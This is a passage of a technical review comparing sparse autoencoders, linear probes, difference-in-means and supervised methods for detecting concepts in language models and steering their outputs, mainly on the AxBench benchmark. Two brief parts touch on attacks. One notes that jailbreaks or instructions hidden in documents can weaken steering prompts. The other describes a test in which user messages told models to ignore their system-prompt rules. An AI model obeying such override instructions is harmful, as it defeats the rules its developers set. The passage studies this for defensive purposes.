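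Barin-Pacela and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with known concepts, using test examples that combined concepts never seen together in training. With up to 500 concepts, a classifier on the sparse codes had an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With many more concepts, sparse coding fell behind the probe because it no longer learned the right directions. When the researchers supplied the true directions, accuracy was about 0.97 for every number of concepts tested.

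SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size. Replacing the autoencoder's single-step encoder with the slower optimisation, while keeping its dictionary, didn't help much, so the main problem was the directions the autoencoder had learned.

The same methods then classified real text on eight of the datasets in SAEBench.

| Average accuracy (%) | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
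|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Classical sparse coding | 92.38 | 95.79 |

The autoencoder tied with the linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small model, and scored a point lower on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma, classical sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was only 0.17 points on each model, which would hardly justify the extra computation for most purposes. However, these datasets don't test new combinations of concepts, where the theory predicts the largest advantage. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public dataset of natural text that does.

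## AxBench: detecting concepts and steering outputs

The probing studies only tested how well a classifier can read an activation. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025 and presented at ICML that July, tests many of the same methods on both detection and steering. In detection, a method must tell whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it must make a model include that concept in its answers. Sparse autoencoders did badly on both tasks, but the other methods ranked very differently on the two.

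### Concepts, examples and hard negatives

Wu and colleagues took the concepts from the short, automatically generated labels on Gemma Scope's autoencoder latents. They sampled 500 labels for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Every concept therefore has a latent that is supposed to represent it, which should favour the autoencoders if the labels are right.

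The supervised methods get 144 training examples per concept, each an instruction with a response, and half of them are positive. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the positive responses, working the concept into its answer to each instruction. The Gemma model under test writes the negative responses by answering other instructions as it normally would, and all concepts share these responses to save money. An example costs less than $0.00006, so the training data for one concept costs less than a cent.

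The test set also contains hard negatives. GPT-4o-mini lists phrases related to the concept, keeps the ones with more than one meaning, and writes responses that use a different meaning. If the concept were baseball, a hard negative might describe a bat asleep in a cave. A classifier that only looked for the word "bat" would wrongly detect baseball in that response.

### Detection results

Most of the methods score every token and use the highest score for the whole text. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini instead reads the text and rates the presence of the concept as 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all concepts and all four layers.

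| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 (a new method, explained below) | 0.938 |
| Prompting | 0.929 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| SAE latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 |

Wu and colleagues found no significant difference among the top three. Difference-in-means, which is just one subtraction, does as well as anything.

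The SAE could have averaged an AUROC of 0.695 even if its latents never responded to the wrong texts. Most latents are zero on most texts, and AUROC counts a tie between a positive and a negative text as half a correct ranking. If a latent is active on 39% of the positive texts and none of the negative ones, it ranks 39% of the pairs correctly and ties the other 61%, which gives 0.39 + 0.305 = 0.695. A latent that responds to many texts of both kinds could also get this score, and the average doesn't show which case is more common.

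For the row on latents chosen with the training examples, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels, computed every latent's AUROC on those examples and kept the best latent for each concept. Detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, with the same autoencoders and still only one latent per concept. The autoencoders evidently contain latents that separate the test texts well, but choosing by the automatic labels usually selects other ones.

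AxBench takes each concept from a latent's label, so a latent with a wrong label is tested on the wrong concept. Kantamneni and colleagues' mislabelled latent, for example, detects Italian places very well, but AxBench would require it to recognise texts about researchers, and it would fail. The 0.695 therefore mainly measures the quality of the labels. It is still the relevant score for anyone who finds a latent by searching a public website for its description, because they rely on the same labels.

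A probe trained on the same examples scores slightly higher than the latent chosen with them (0.940 against 0.917), consistent with the 113-dataset study. Because there are thousands of latents to choose from, the one that scores best on the training examples may respond to something other than the concept.

The bag-of-words classifier splits a text at the spaces, counts the words and fits a logistic regression to the counts. It uses no activations and ignores word order, yet it scores 0.914, almost the same as the best latent. Most of these concepts must therefore come with a recognisable vocabulary.

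Some of the useful words may be unrelated to the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a classifier can partly succeed by learning which model wrote a text. Wu and colleagues say that the word-count baseline exploits statistical biases in the generated text. The hard negatives limit this shortcut, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. If half of the negatives were hard, a classifier that recognised only GPT-4o-mini's style would rank the positive example higher in every pair with an ordinary negative and in half of the pairs with a hard one, for an AUROC of 0.75. Style alone would then not explain an AUROC of 0.914, but it could give every method that trains on these examples an advantage over a latent chosen by its label.

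The detection test is therefore a poor way to compare good methods. The best method scores only 0.028 above word counts, so a score above 0.9 is weak evidence that a direction represents a concept inside the model. The test is more informative about the latents chosen by label, because they score more than 0.2 below word counts.

Even the best-scoring methods would produce many false alarms on ordinary text, where most concepts are rare. If the scores of positive and negative texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 can catch about 86% of the positives while wrongly flagging about 14% of the negatives. With 100 negatives for every positive, that means roughly 16 false alarms for each correct detection. Wu and colleagues' published code includes a version of the test with this ratio.

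### How the judge scores steering

In the steering test, the Gemma model answers instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a general set of chatbot requests, while one of the methods is used to insert the concept into its answers. GPT-4o-mini scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three measures. The concept score rates how well the answer includes the concept, the instruction score rates how well it responds to the request, and the fluency score rates the language.

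The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. In the invented example below, the request is for advice on boiling an egg and the concept is baseball.

| Steering | Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
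|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Good advice, no baseball | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| About right | Good but clumsy advice that compares the minutes to innings | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Too strong | The word "baseball" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

A method that left the model unchanged would score 1.33 out of 2 with an ordinary mean, but it scores 0 with the harmonic mean. RAVEL's score had the same weakness as the ordinary mean, since a method that did nothing got about half marks.

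The best steering strength differs between methods and concepts, so Wu and colleagues tried several. They sampled ten instructions for each concept, used five to pick the strength and scored the method on the other five. This avoids inflating a method's score with a strength that happened to suit the test instructions, though a choice based on five answers is noisy.

Each answer scores 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because no score falls between 0 and 1, an average well below 1 means that the method often failed and scored 0. A method that averages 0.165, for example, must have scored 0 on at least 83% of its answers.

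### Steering results

The table includes two fine-tuning methods that train on the positive examples. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns an edit to the activations that can use several directions. The columns for the two models show averages over the layers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
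| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its automatic label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest, but its average of 0.894 is still far below the maximum of 2. That average means that at least a tenth of its answers scored 0, and possibly as many as half.

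The linear probe was one of the best detectors, equal to difference-in-means and far better than the SAE. But it steered worse than the SAE, and difference-in-means steered more than twice as well as the probe. A benchmark that tested only detection or only steering would have given a misleading picture of these methods.

Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples raised detection by 0.22 but slightly lowered steering. The latent that best detects a concept is apparently no better for steering outputs towards it. Wrong latent labels may still partly explain the SAE's poor steering, but choosing latents by how well they detect concepts doesn't fix it. Later reruns steered much better by choosing latents in other ways.

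Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the SAE concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. Prompting had a win rate of about 95%, LoReFT 89%, ReFT-r1 82%, difference-in-means 59% and the probe 43%. The SAE and the probe both score 0 on most answers, so many of the comparisons between them must be ties. Ties pull every rate towards 50%, so among the concepts with a clear winner, the probe won less than 43% of the time and difference-in-means more than 59%.

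Wu and colleagues also tried steering with the SAE by clamping a latent's value instead of adding its direction, but this worked less well than addition on the Gemma models. Anthropic had clamped a latent to a high value in its 2024 demonstration Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that brought nearly every conversation round to the bridge.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

A probe looks for whatever separates two sets of activations, and the best direction for that can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. A small example shows how. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first holds the strength of the concept, $c$, plus some unrelated quantity $n$, such as how formal the text is. The second holds only $n$:

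$$x = (c + n,\; n)$$

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives exactly $c$, so the ideal probe is $w = (1, -1)$. But the concept affects only the first coordinate, so the right direction for steering is $(1, 0)$. Adding the probe's direction would strengthen the concept but also make the text less formal. In a real model with thousands of coordinates, a probe may make many such corrections, and all of them become side effects when its direction is used for steering.

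Difference-in-means avoids this problem in the example if the positive and negative texts are equally formal on average, because the $n$ terms then cancel and the difference points along $(1, 0)$. An SAE uses separate directions, detecting a concept with its encoder and steering with its decoder. Jørgensen and Hansen give much the same reason for treating the decoder's directions as the concepts.

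This explanation fits the order of the three methods, but it doesn't explain why difference-in-means only reaches 0.239. The training data may be partly responsible. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the difference between their averages includes the difference between the two models' writing styles, and steering adds that difference too. A simpler possibility is that none of these methods uses the model's steered output to choose its direction.

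### How ReFT-r1 learns its direction

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), uses a single direction $w$ for each concept, as difference-in-means does. But it trains that direction for both detection and steering at the same time.

Detection comes first. For each token's activation $x_i$, the method computes

$$a_i = \max(0,\; x_i \cdot w)$$

It then takes the $k$ largest of these values in the text, averages them, and uses the average as the strength of the edit:

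$$x_i' = x_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} a_j\Big)\, w$$

The method adds the same vector to every token's activation. Suppose six tokens have the values 0, 0.2, 3, 0.1, 5 and 0, and $k$ is 2. The two largest values average 4, so the method adds $4w$ to all six activations.

The model runs with these edited activations, and training adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} a_i$$

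The first term is the usual language-modelling loss. It is low when the edited model assigns high probability to each token $y_t$ of the training response, given the instruction and the tokens before it. The second term penalises the values outside the top $k$, which in the example add up to 0.3. It pushes $w$ towards a direction that responds strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest.

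The edit makes the response more likely only if $w$ both detects the concept and pushes the model towards it. If $w$ doesn't detect the concept, the edit has almost no strength. If it detects the concept but pushes the model towards something else, the edit makes the response less likely. A probe only has to detect the concept.

Training on the model's output can't be the only reason ReFT-r1 steers better. Wu and colleagues also tested a supervised steering vector, which trains on output too, learning one vector to add to every activation so that the positive responses become more likely. It detected concepts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.912, but its steering score was only 0.026, the lowest of any method.

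Several differences could explain this gap. During training, the steering vector's edit has the same size for every text, while ReFT-r1 sets the size from the text. ReFT-r1 is therefore trained with its direction at many strengths, which is closer to the test conditions. Wu and colleagues also scaled the directions from ReFT-r1, the probe and difference-in-means to length 1 before steering, but they don't list the steering vector among the methods they scaled, so the strengths they tried may have suited it badly. For methods that do both tasks, they tuned settings on detection and wouldn't have noticed a setting that steered poorly. Without an experiment that changes these things one at a time, we can't tell which matters, and a score of 0.026 is weak evidence against output training.

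Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1 competitive on both tasks. That is clearly true for detection, and it holds for steering at layer 10 of the smaller model, where ReFT-r1 scores 0.633 on their leaderboard and prompting scores 0.698. On Gemma-2-9B, however, ReFT-r1 gets about half of prompting's steering score, and much less than half at layer 31. Its advantage over the SAE is much more secure, because its average steering score is more than three times as high and both methods edit the model in the same way, by adding one direction.

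Wu and colleagues released dictionaries of 16,000 concepts for both ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means, which weakens the argument that SAEs scale better because they provide thousands of directions at once. Supervised methods need new data for each concept, but the examples cost less than a cent per concept, or less than $160 for all 16,000. Wu and colleagues still needed a list of concepts to start with, and they took theirs from SAE labels.

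### Shallow labels, mismatched autoencoders and the judge

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels are often shallow. A vague or narrow label makes the task harder for every method, because the judge compares the answer with the label's wording. When Jørgensen and Hansen used simpler labels in their rerun, prompting scored higher too, possibly because the model interpreted them more accurately. Strange concepts may therefore have lowered prompting's score of 0.894, and they account for part of the SAE's low score. But poor labels can't explain the whole gap between the methods, because all of them received the same concepts.

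A second limitation is that some of the autoencoders were not trained on activations from the model they were used to edit. For Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base model, before its chat training, and applied them to the chat version. For Gemma-2-9B, they had autoencoders trained on the chat model.

If this mismatch were the main problem, the SAE should do clearly better on the 9B model. Its steering scores are practically the same on both models, at 0.16 and 0.17, and its detection is worse on the 9B model, with AUROCs of 0.631 and 0.659 compared with 0.735 and 0.755 on the smaller one. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test, but there is no sign that matching autoencoders would have improved the SAE's results. Jørgensen and Hansen also point out that the labelled autoencoders were not the sparsest available, though their own checks suggest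 that this matters little for steering.

GPT-4o-mini graded the steered answers, but it also wrote the positive examples and the steering prompts, so any quirk in how it interprets a concept could help prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had Danish bachelor students rate some steered texts, and the students gave higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini on some of the scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that GPT-4o-mini favoured one method over another, but the trial was small. They also found several answers that matched the concept closely, or even exactly, but got a concept score of 0. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, one wrong 0 reduces it to 0, even for an answer that might otherwise have scored 2.

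### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. A steering vector has to push the model into a state that may never have occurred in training. They describe steering with latents as a controlled way to damage the model, and don't expect it to match prompting in production.

The scores support the idea that prompting benefits from chat training. Prompting scores 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. None of the trained methods gains nearly as much, and the SAE's score hardly changes. On the 2B model, LoReFT matches prompting. How far prompting leads therefore depends a lot on the model, and a base model without chat training might produce a different ranking.

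The defence of prompting is that people who want to control a model can already use this training. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025), one of AxBench's two lead authors, argues that research on steering should always start with a prompting baseline. Wu also disputes the common claim that steering is worth using because it uses few resources. For a typical model with 7 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, a steering prompt of 100 tokens adds about 2.5% to the memory needed for the context, while a steering vector adds about 0.02%. Few users would notice either increase, and the prompt's share shrinks as contexts get longer.

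Whether comparing SAEs with prompting is fair depends on what we want to learn. Prompting is the right baseline for choosing a tool to make a chatbot mention baseball. It is hardly relevant to judging whether an SAE has found the direction a model uses for baseball, because a model can follow an instruction well whether or not anyone has found that direction. Difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 are better baselines for that purpose, since they also add a direction and don't benefit from instruction training. The SAE does worse than both, though the gap with difference-in-means is much smaller. Leaving out prompting would therefore make steering in general look better, but it would not change the SAE's position much.

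AxBench's original steering test leaves out situations in which prompting has a real disadvantage. *On representation steering* notes that a user's jailbreak, or instructions hidden in a document the model reads, can override or weaken a steering prompt. This matters most when the aim is to stop a model from discussing something. In the test, the model only has to add a concept to its answers to ordinary requests, and no one tries to undo the steering, so the results can't show whether editing the activations would resist such attempts better.

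## Repeats of the AxBench steering test with better features and training

In AxBench, steering with a sparse autoencoder's latents scored 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Researchers have since repeated the test with latents chosen for their effect on the model's output, and with new ways of learning a steering direction from examples. The autoencoders' scores roughly tripled, though changes in the concepts and the scoring account for part of the increase. Some supervised methods now match or beat prompting.

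### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, point out that a latent can respond to a concept in the input without making the model write about it. They distinguish input features, which capture patterns in the model's input, from output features, which change the text it generates.

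They use the logit lens to find the tokens a latent promotes. It passes the latent's decoder direction through the model's final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and they keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A latent has a high input score if the tokens that activate it most are also on this list.

One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82, and its top tokens were all forms of "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 for the word "hair" had an input score of 0, but amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

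The output score measures this second kind of effect. The model reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while the researchers strongly amplify the latent. They then check which of the latent's 20 tokens the model ranks highest as the next word. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{amplified} - P_{normal}$$

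Rank hardly affects the output score of any likely token, because with 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary, even the 100th-ranked token gets a factor of 0.9996. The score is therefore almost the same as the increase in the token's probability. The "hair" latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent scored 0.000005. Each score takes about six seconds to compute and requires no labelled examples.

Few latents score high on both measures. In a sample of 100 latents per layer, those in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. This may explain why using labelled examples to choose latents in AxBench improved detection but not steering, since the examples select latents that respond to the input.

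Arad, Mueller and Belinkov first tested the output score by counting how often the steered text contained any of the latent's 20 tokens. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no difference. But the output score uses the same 20 tokens, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. AxBench is a better test because its judge checks the text for the concept named in the label.

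### What the filter adds on AxBench

The AxBench rerun used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov copied the scores in the last three rows from the original benchmark.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
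| SAE rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement for the filtered latents over the original AxBench scores. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, however, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the total rise happened before they applied any filter.

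They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting point. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. The order of averaging may also matter, because they averaged the concept, instruction and fluency scores over the five test answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one fluent answer is full of baseball but ignores the request, scoring 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the request but never mentions baseball, scoring 0, 2 and 2. The harmonic mean of each answer is 0. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, and it removes much of the penalty for answers that score 0 on one measure.

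The competing methods' scores come from the original judge and scoring method, so the rankings in the table are unreliable. At layer 31, the filtered latents beat ReFT-r1 by 0.069, but the unexplained rise before filtering was 0.247. The paper also reports that the filtered score at layer 20 is 90.7% of the best comparable method's. That percentage matches LoRA's score of 0.602, but it would be 87% against ReFT-r1's higher score of 0.630.

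The filter also drops a concept from the average when its latent fails, whereas the copied scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. In the earlier experiment across all layers, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents. The output score helps predict which latents are worth trying, but steering towards a concept whose latent fails the filter still requires another method.

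### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with human-written ones. They took posts and comments from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network where users tag their posts by topic, for example "baseball". The forums covered subjects including law, cooking and sports. Jørgensen and Hansen then looked for latents whose activity matched the tags, using Gemma-2-9B and autoencoders with about 131,000 latents at layers 17 and 32.

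For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent was active. If this share exceeded a threshold, the latent predicted the tag. They then compared the predictions with the real tags using a calibrated F1 score:

$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag. Ordinary F1 scores depend on how common a tag is, so they aren't comparable between tags. The calibrated version estimates what the score would be if every tag had the same frequency, $\pi_0$, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001.

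This low value means that false positives lower the score sharply. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Each false positive then counts as about ten. One latent finds 60 of the tagged posts and wrongly flags 10 others, while another finds only 40 but wrongly flags none. The first latent has the higher ordinary F1 (0.71 against 0.57), but the second has the higher calibrated F1 (0.57 against 0.46). Jørgensen and Hansen think this helps because a post can mention Europe in passing without having a "Europe" tag. Penalising false positives heavily favours a high threshold, which matches latents to the main topic of a post.

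They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag for each forum. For each pair, they steered answers to 20 instructions at 20 strengths. For cross-validation, they picked a strength using the answers to 15 of the instructions, scored it on the other five, and repeated this with different splits.

Average scores for several forums were about equal to AxBench's LoRA scores of roughly 0.6, though prompting still scored higher. Tuning on the test cases is unlikely to explain the result, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose their settings using layer 32 and seven of the forums, then got similar results on layer 17 and the other four forums.

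The latents scored almost as well as prompting on the concept score alone, so the remaining gap must come mostly from answers that didn't follow the request or were badly written. When the researchers amplified a "China" latent and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave that answer full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

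### How far the match with LoRA holds

The LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts and layers. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags, which are simpler than many of AxBench's labels. Prompting scored higher with these tags, and LoRA might have too. So latents steer towards easy concepts about as well as LoRA steers towards harder ones.

The choice of concepts also favours the autoencoder. AxBench drew its concepts from a sample of latents, including badly labelled ones. Jørgensen and Hansen started with every tag on a forum and kept the 50 pairs in which a latent fitted a tag best. This is a reasonable way to test whether autoencoders contain any directions that control topics people recognise, and they clearly do. But it doesn't show how well an autoencoder would steer towards a topic chosen in advance. A fairer comparison would train LoRA and difference-in-means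 on the same 50 tags, using the posts as labelled examples.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent, and so did AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used a single strength for all of them. In the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues state that they chose the steering factor for each method "independently for every concept". They also multiplied it by the latent's own maximum activation, so even the same factor would have produced different strengths. The difference is that AxBench used five answers to pick the strength, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used 15. A better choice of strength may have helped a little, but it can't be the main reason for the higher scores.

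Two of Jørgensen and Hansen's checks support that conclusion. They sampled 100 latents with their public labels, and these scored about as badly as in AxBench. They also took the latents their method had selected and replaced the tags with the original public labels. These latents still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter, so the method finds better latents as well as better names for them. The filter improved steering only modestly.

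The method has so far worked on only one model. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried it on Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama Scope autoencoders, they couldn't steer the model well.

### Interpretability scores and sparsity

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents that are easier to understand are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model write a description of each latent and then use it to predict which texts would activate the latent. To measure steering, they used AxBench's scoring on 100 latents from each autoencoder.

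The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two randomly chosen autoencoders is also better at steering about 65% of the time.

The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active latents per token. It fell to 0.18 at 160 active latents and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. But each level had only 15 autoencoders from three models, so a model that happened to do well on both measures could have produced much of the correlation.

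Jørgensen and Hansen present their results as contradicting Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability predicts steering performance better among sparser autoencoders. They compared sparser and less sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope and found little difference in steering. Both results could be right, because a stronger link between interpretability and steering doesn't imply that sparser autoencoders steer better.

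Wang and colleagues proposed another way of choosing latents. They amplify one latent and measure how much this changes the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. They prefer latents that cause a large change in either direction. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on which tokens the latent promotes.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
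|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in next-token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Filtering by output score again nearly doubled the steering score, this time on newly trained autoencoders, which makes the benefit of filtering more credible. The new measure beat the output score by 52.52% according to the paper, but the scores in the table give increases of 41%, 37% and 13%, or 30% on average. Some of this gain may come from selecting on the outcome, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents for each autoencoder and kept the group that steered best.

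They report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the selected latents, based on a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and each autoencoder's percentage gain from selection. An autoencoder that starts with a low score can easily have a large percentage gain and still end with a lower score than the others, so this correlation doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected latents steer.

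Other work supports the view that the usual ways of choosing latents are poor. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best choice for steering. Latents that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe often steered about as well, even if they ranked lower. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) optimised a combination of latents instead of picking one. It steered towards six levels of thinking from an educational scale, such as "understand" and "create", and used AxBench's scoring to measure the results. The method scored highest on five of the six levels, though often by a small margin. On "understand" it scored 0.950, compared with 0.907 for a dense alternative.

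### RePS: training on pairs of answers

Supervised methods have improved more on AxBench's own concepts. Most of the original ones learned only from answers that contained the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced reference-free preference steering (RePS), which uses two answers to each instruction $x$: one with the concept, $y^c$, and an ordinary one, $y$. When the steering vector $w$ is added, the first should become more likely than the second:

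$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p(y^c \mid x, \text{add } w) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x, \text{add } w)$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ stops long answers from counting more. The weight $\beta$ is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model gives the concept answer a low probability, such as a recipe full of baseball references. A second term, $\Delta^-$, rewards the ordinary answer over the concept answer when the part of the activation along $w$ is removed. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+) - \log\sigma(\Delta^-)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function.

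Wu, Yu and colleagues also varied the steering strength at random during training. In the original results, a vector trained on the model's output scored only 0.026. With random strengths and a thorough search over settings, the same kind of training averaged 0.65 on AxBench's four layers. The new objective, RePS, raised this to 0.72. Most of the improvement therefore came from better training practice, and the original 0.026 is weak evidence of how well training on output can work.

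A single RePS vector averages 0.72, about halfway between ReFT-r1 (0.54) and prompting (0.89). The result varies a lot by layer. RePS scores higher than prompting at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B (0.756 to 0.698) but lower at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B (0.624 to 1.072). On the newer Gemma-3 12B and 27B models, it reaches 83% and 82% of prompting's score, though these tests covered only 100 concepts.

The same vectors can suppress a concept, so Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether users could undo the suppression. They used 20 rules like those developers put in system prompts, and wrote user messages telling the model to ignore them. On the 27B model, the RePS vector scored 0.734 for suppression. A system prompt scored 0.275 when it came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after. Larger models follow instructions better, including instructions to disregard earlier ones. But when users asked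 for one of AxBench's concepts without attacking the system prompt, prompting suppressed it better, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 for steering.

### HyperSteer: generating a vector for each request

RePS needs separate training for every concept. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second network, trained on about 16,000 concepts, to produce steering vectors. This network starts as a copy of the Gemma model with some of the later layers removed. It takes a description of the concept and the main model's activations on the user's request, and outputs a vector to add at layer 20.

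| Concepts | Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Seen in training | Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| New | HyperSteer | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| New | Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer matches prompting on concepts in its training data and reaches 80% and 86% of prompting's score on new ones. On the 9B model, its score on new concepts is far above the 0.630 that ReFT-r1 gets after training on each concept.

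The method depends heavily on seeing the request. A version that read only the concept's description, and so used the same vector for every request, scored 0.633 on new concepts with the 9B model. This weakens the result as evidence about interpretability, because the full version has a second language model read an instruction and decide how to change the activations each time, which is similar to what the main model does with a prompt. It can succeed without identifying one direction that represents the concept.

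### Imitating a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, used prompting as the thing to learn from. They ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt had changed the activations strongly on some tokens and hardly at all on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore computes a strength for each token from its activation $x$:

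$$x' = x + \alpha\,\max(0,\; x \cdot w + b)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, $w$ and $b$ determine where to apply it, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$ so that the steered activations match the ones the prompt produces.

The table compares this with the other methods on AxBench's layer 20 concepts. Heyman and Vandeputte copied the scores for prompting, ReFT-r1, RePS and HyperSteer from the earlier papers.

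| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Imitation at one layer, same strength on every token | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Imitation at one layer, strength varies by token | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| HyperSteer, seen concepts | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Imitation at all layers, strength varies by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

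The version that intervenes at every layer beats prompting on both models because it includes the concept more reliably, but its answers on the 2B model are noticeably less relevant to the request. At a single layer of the 9B model, varying the steering strength by token made no difference, so imitating the prompt's activations was enough to produce the gain there.

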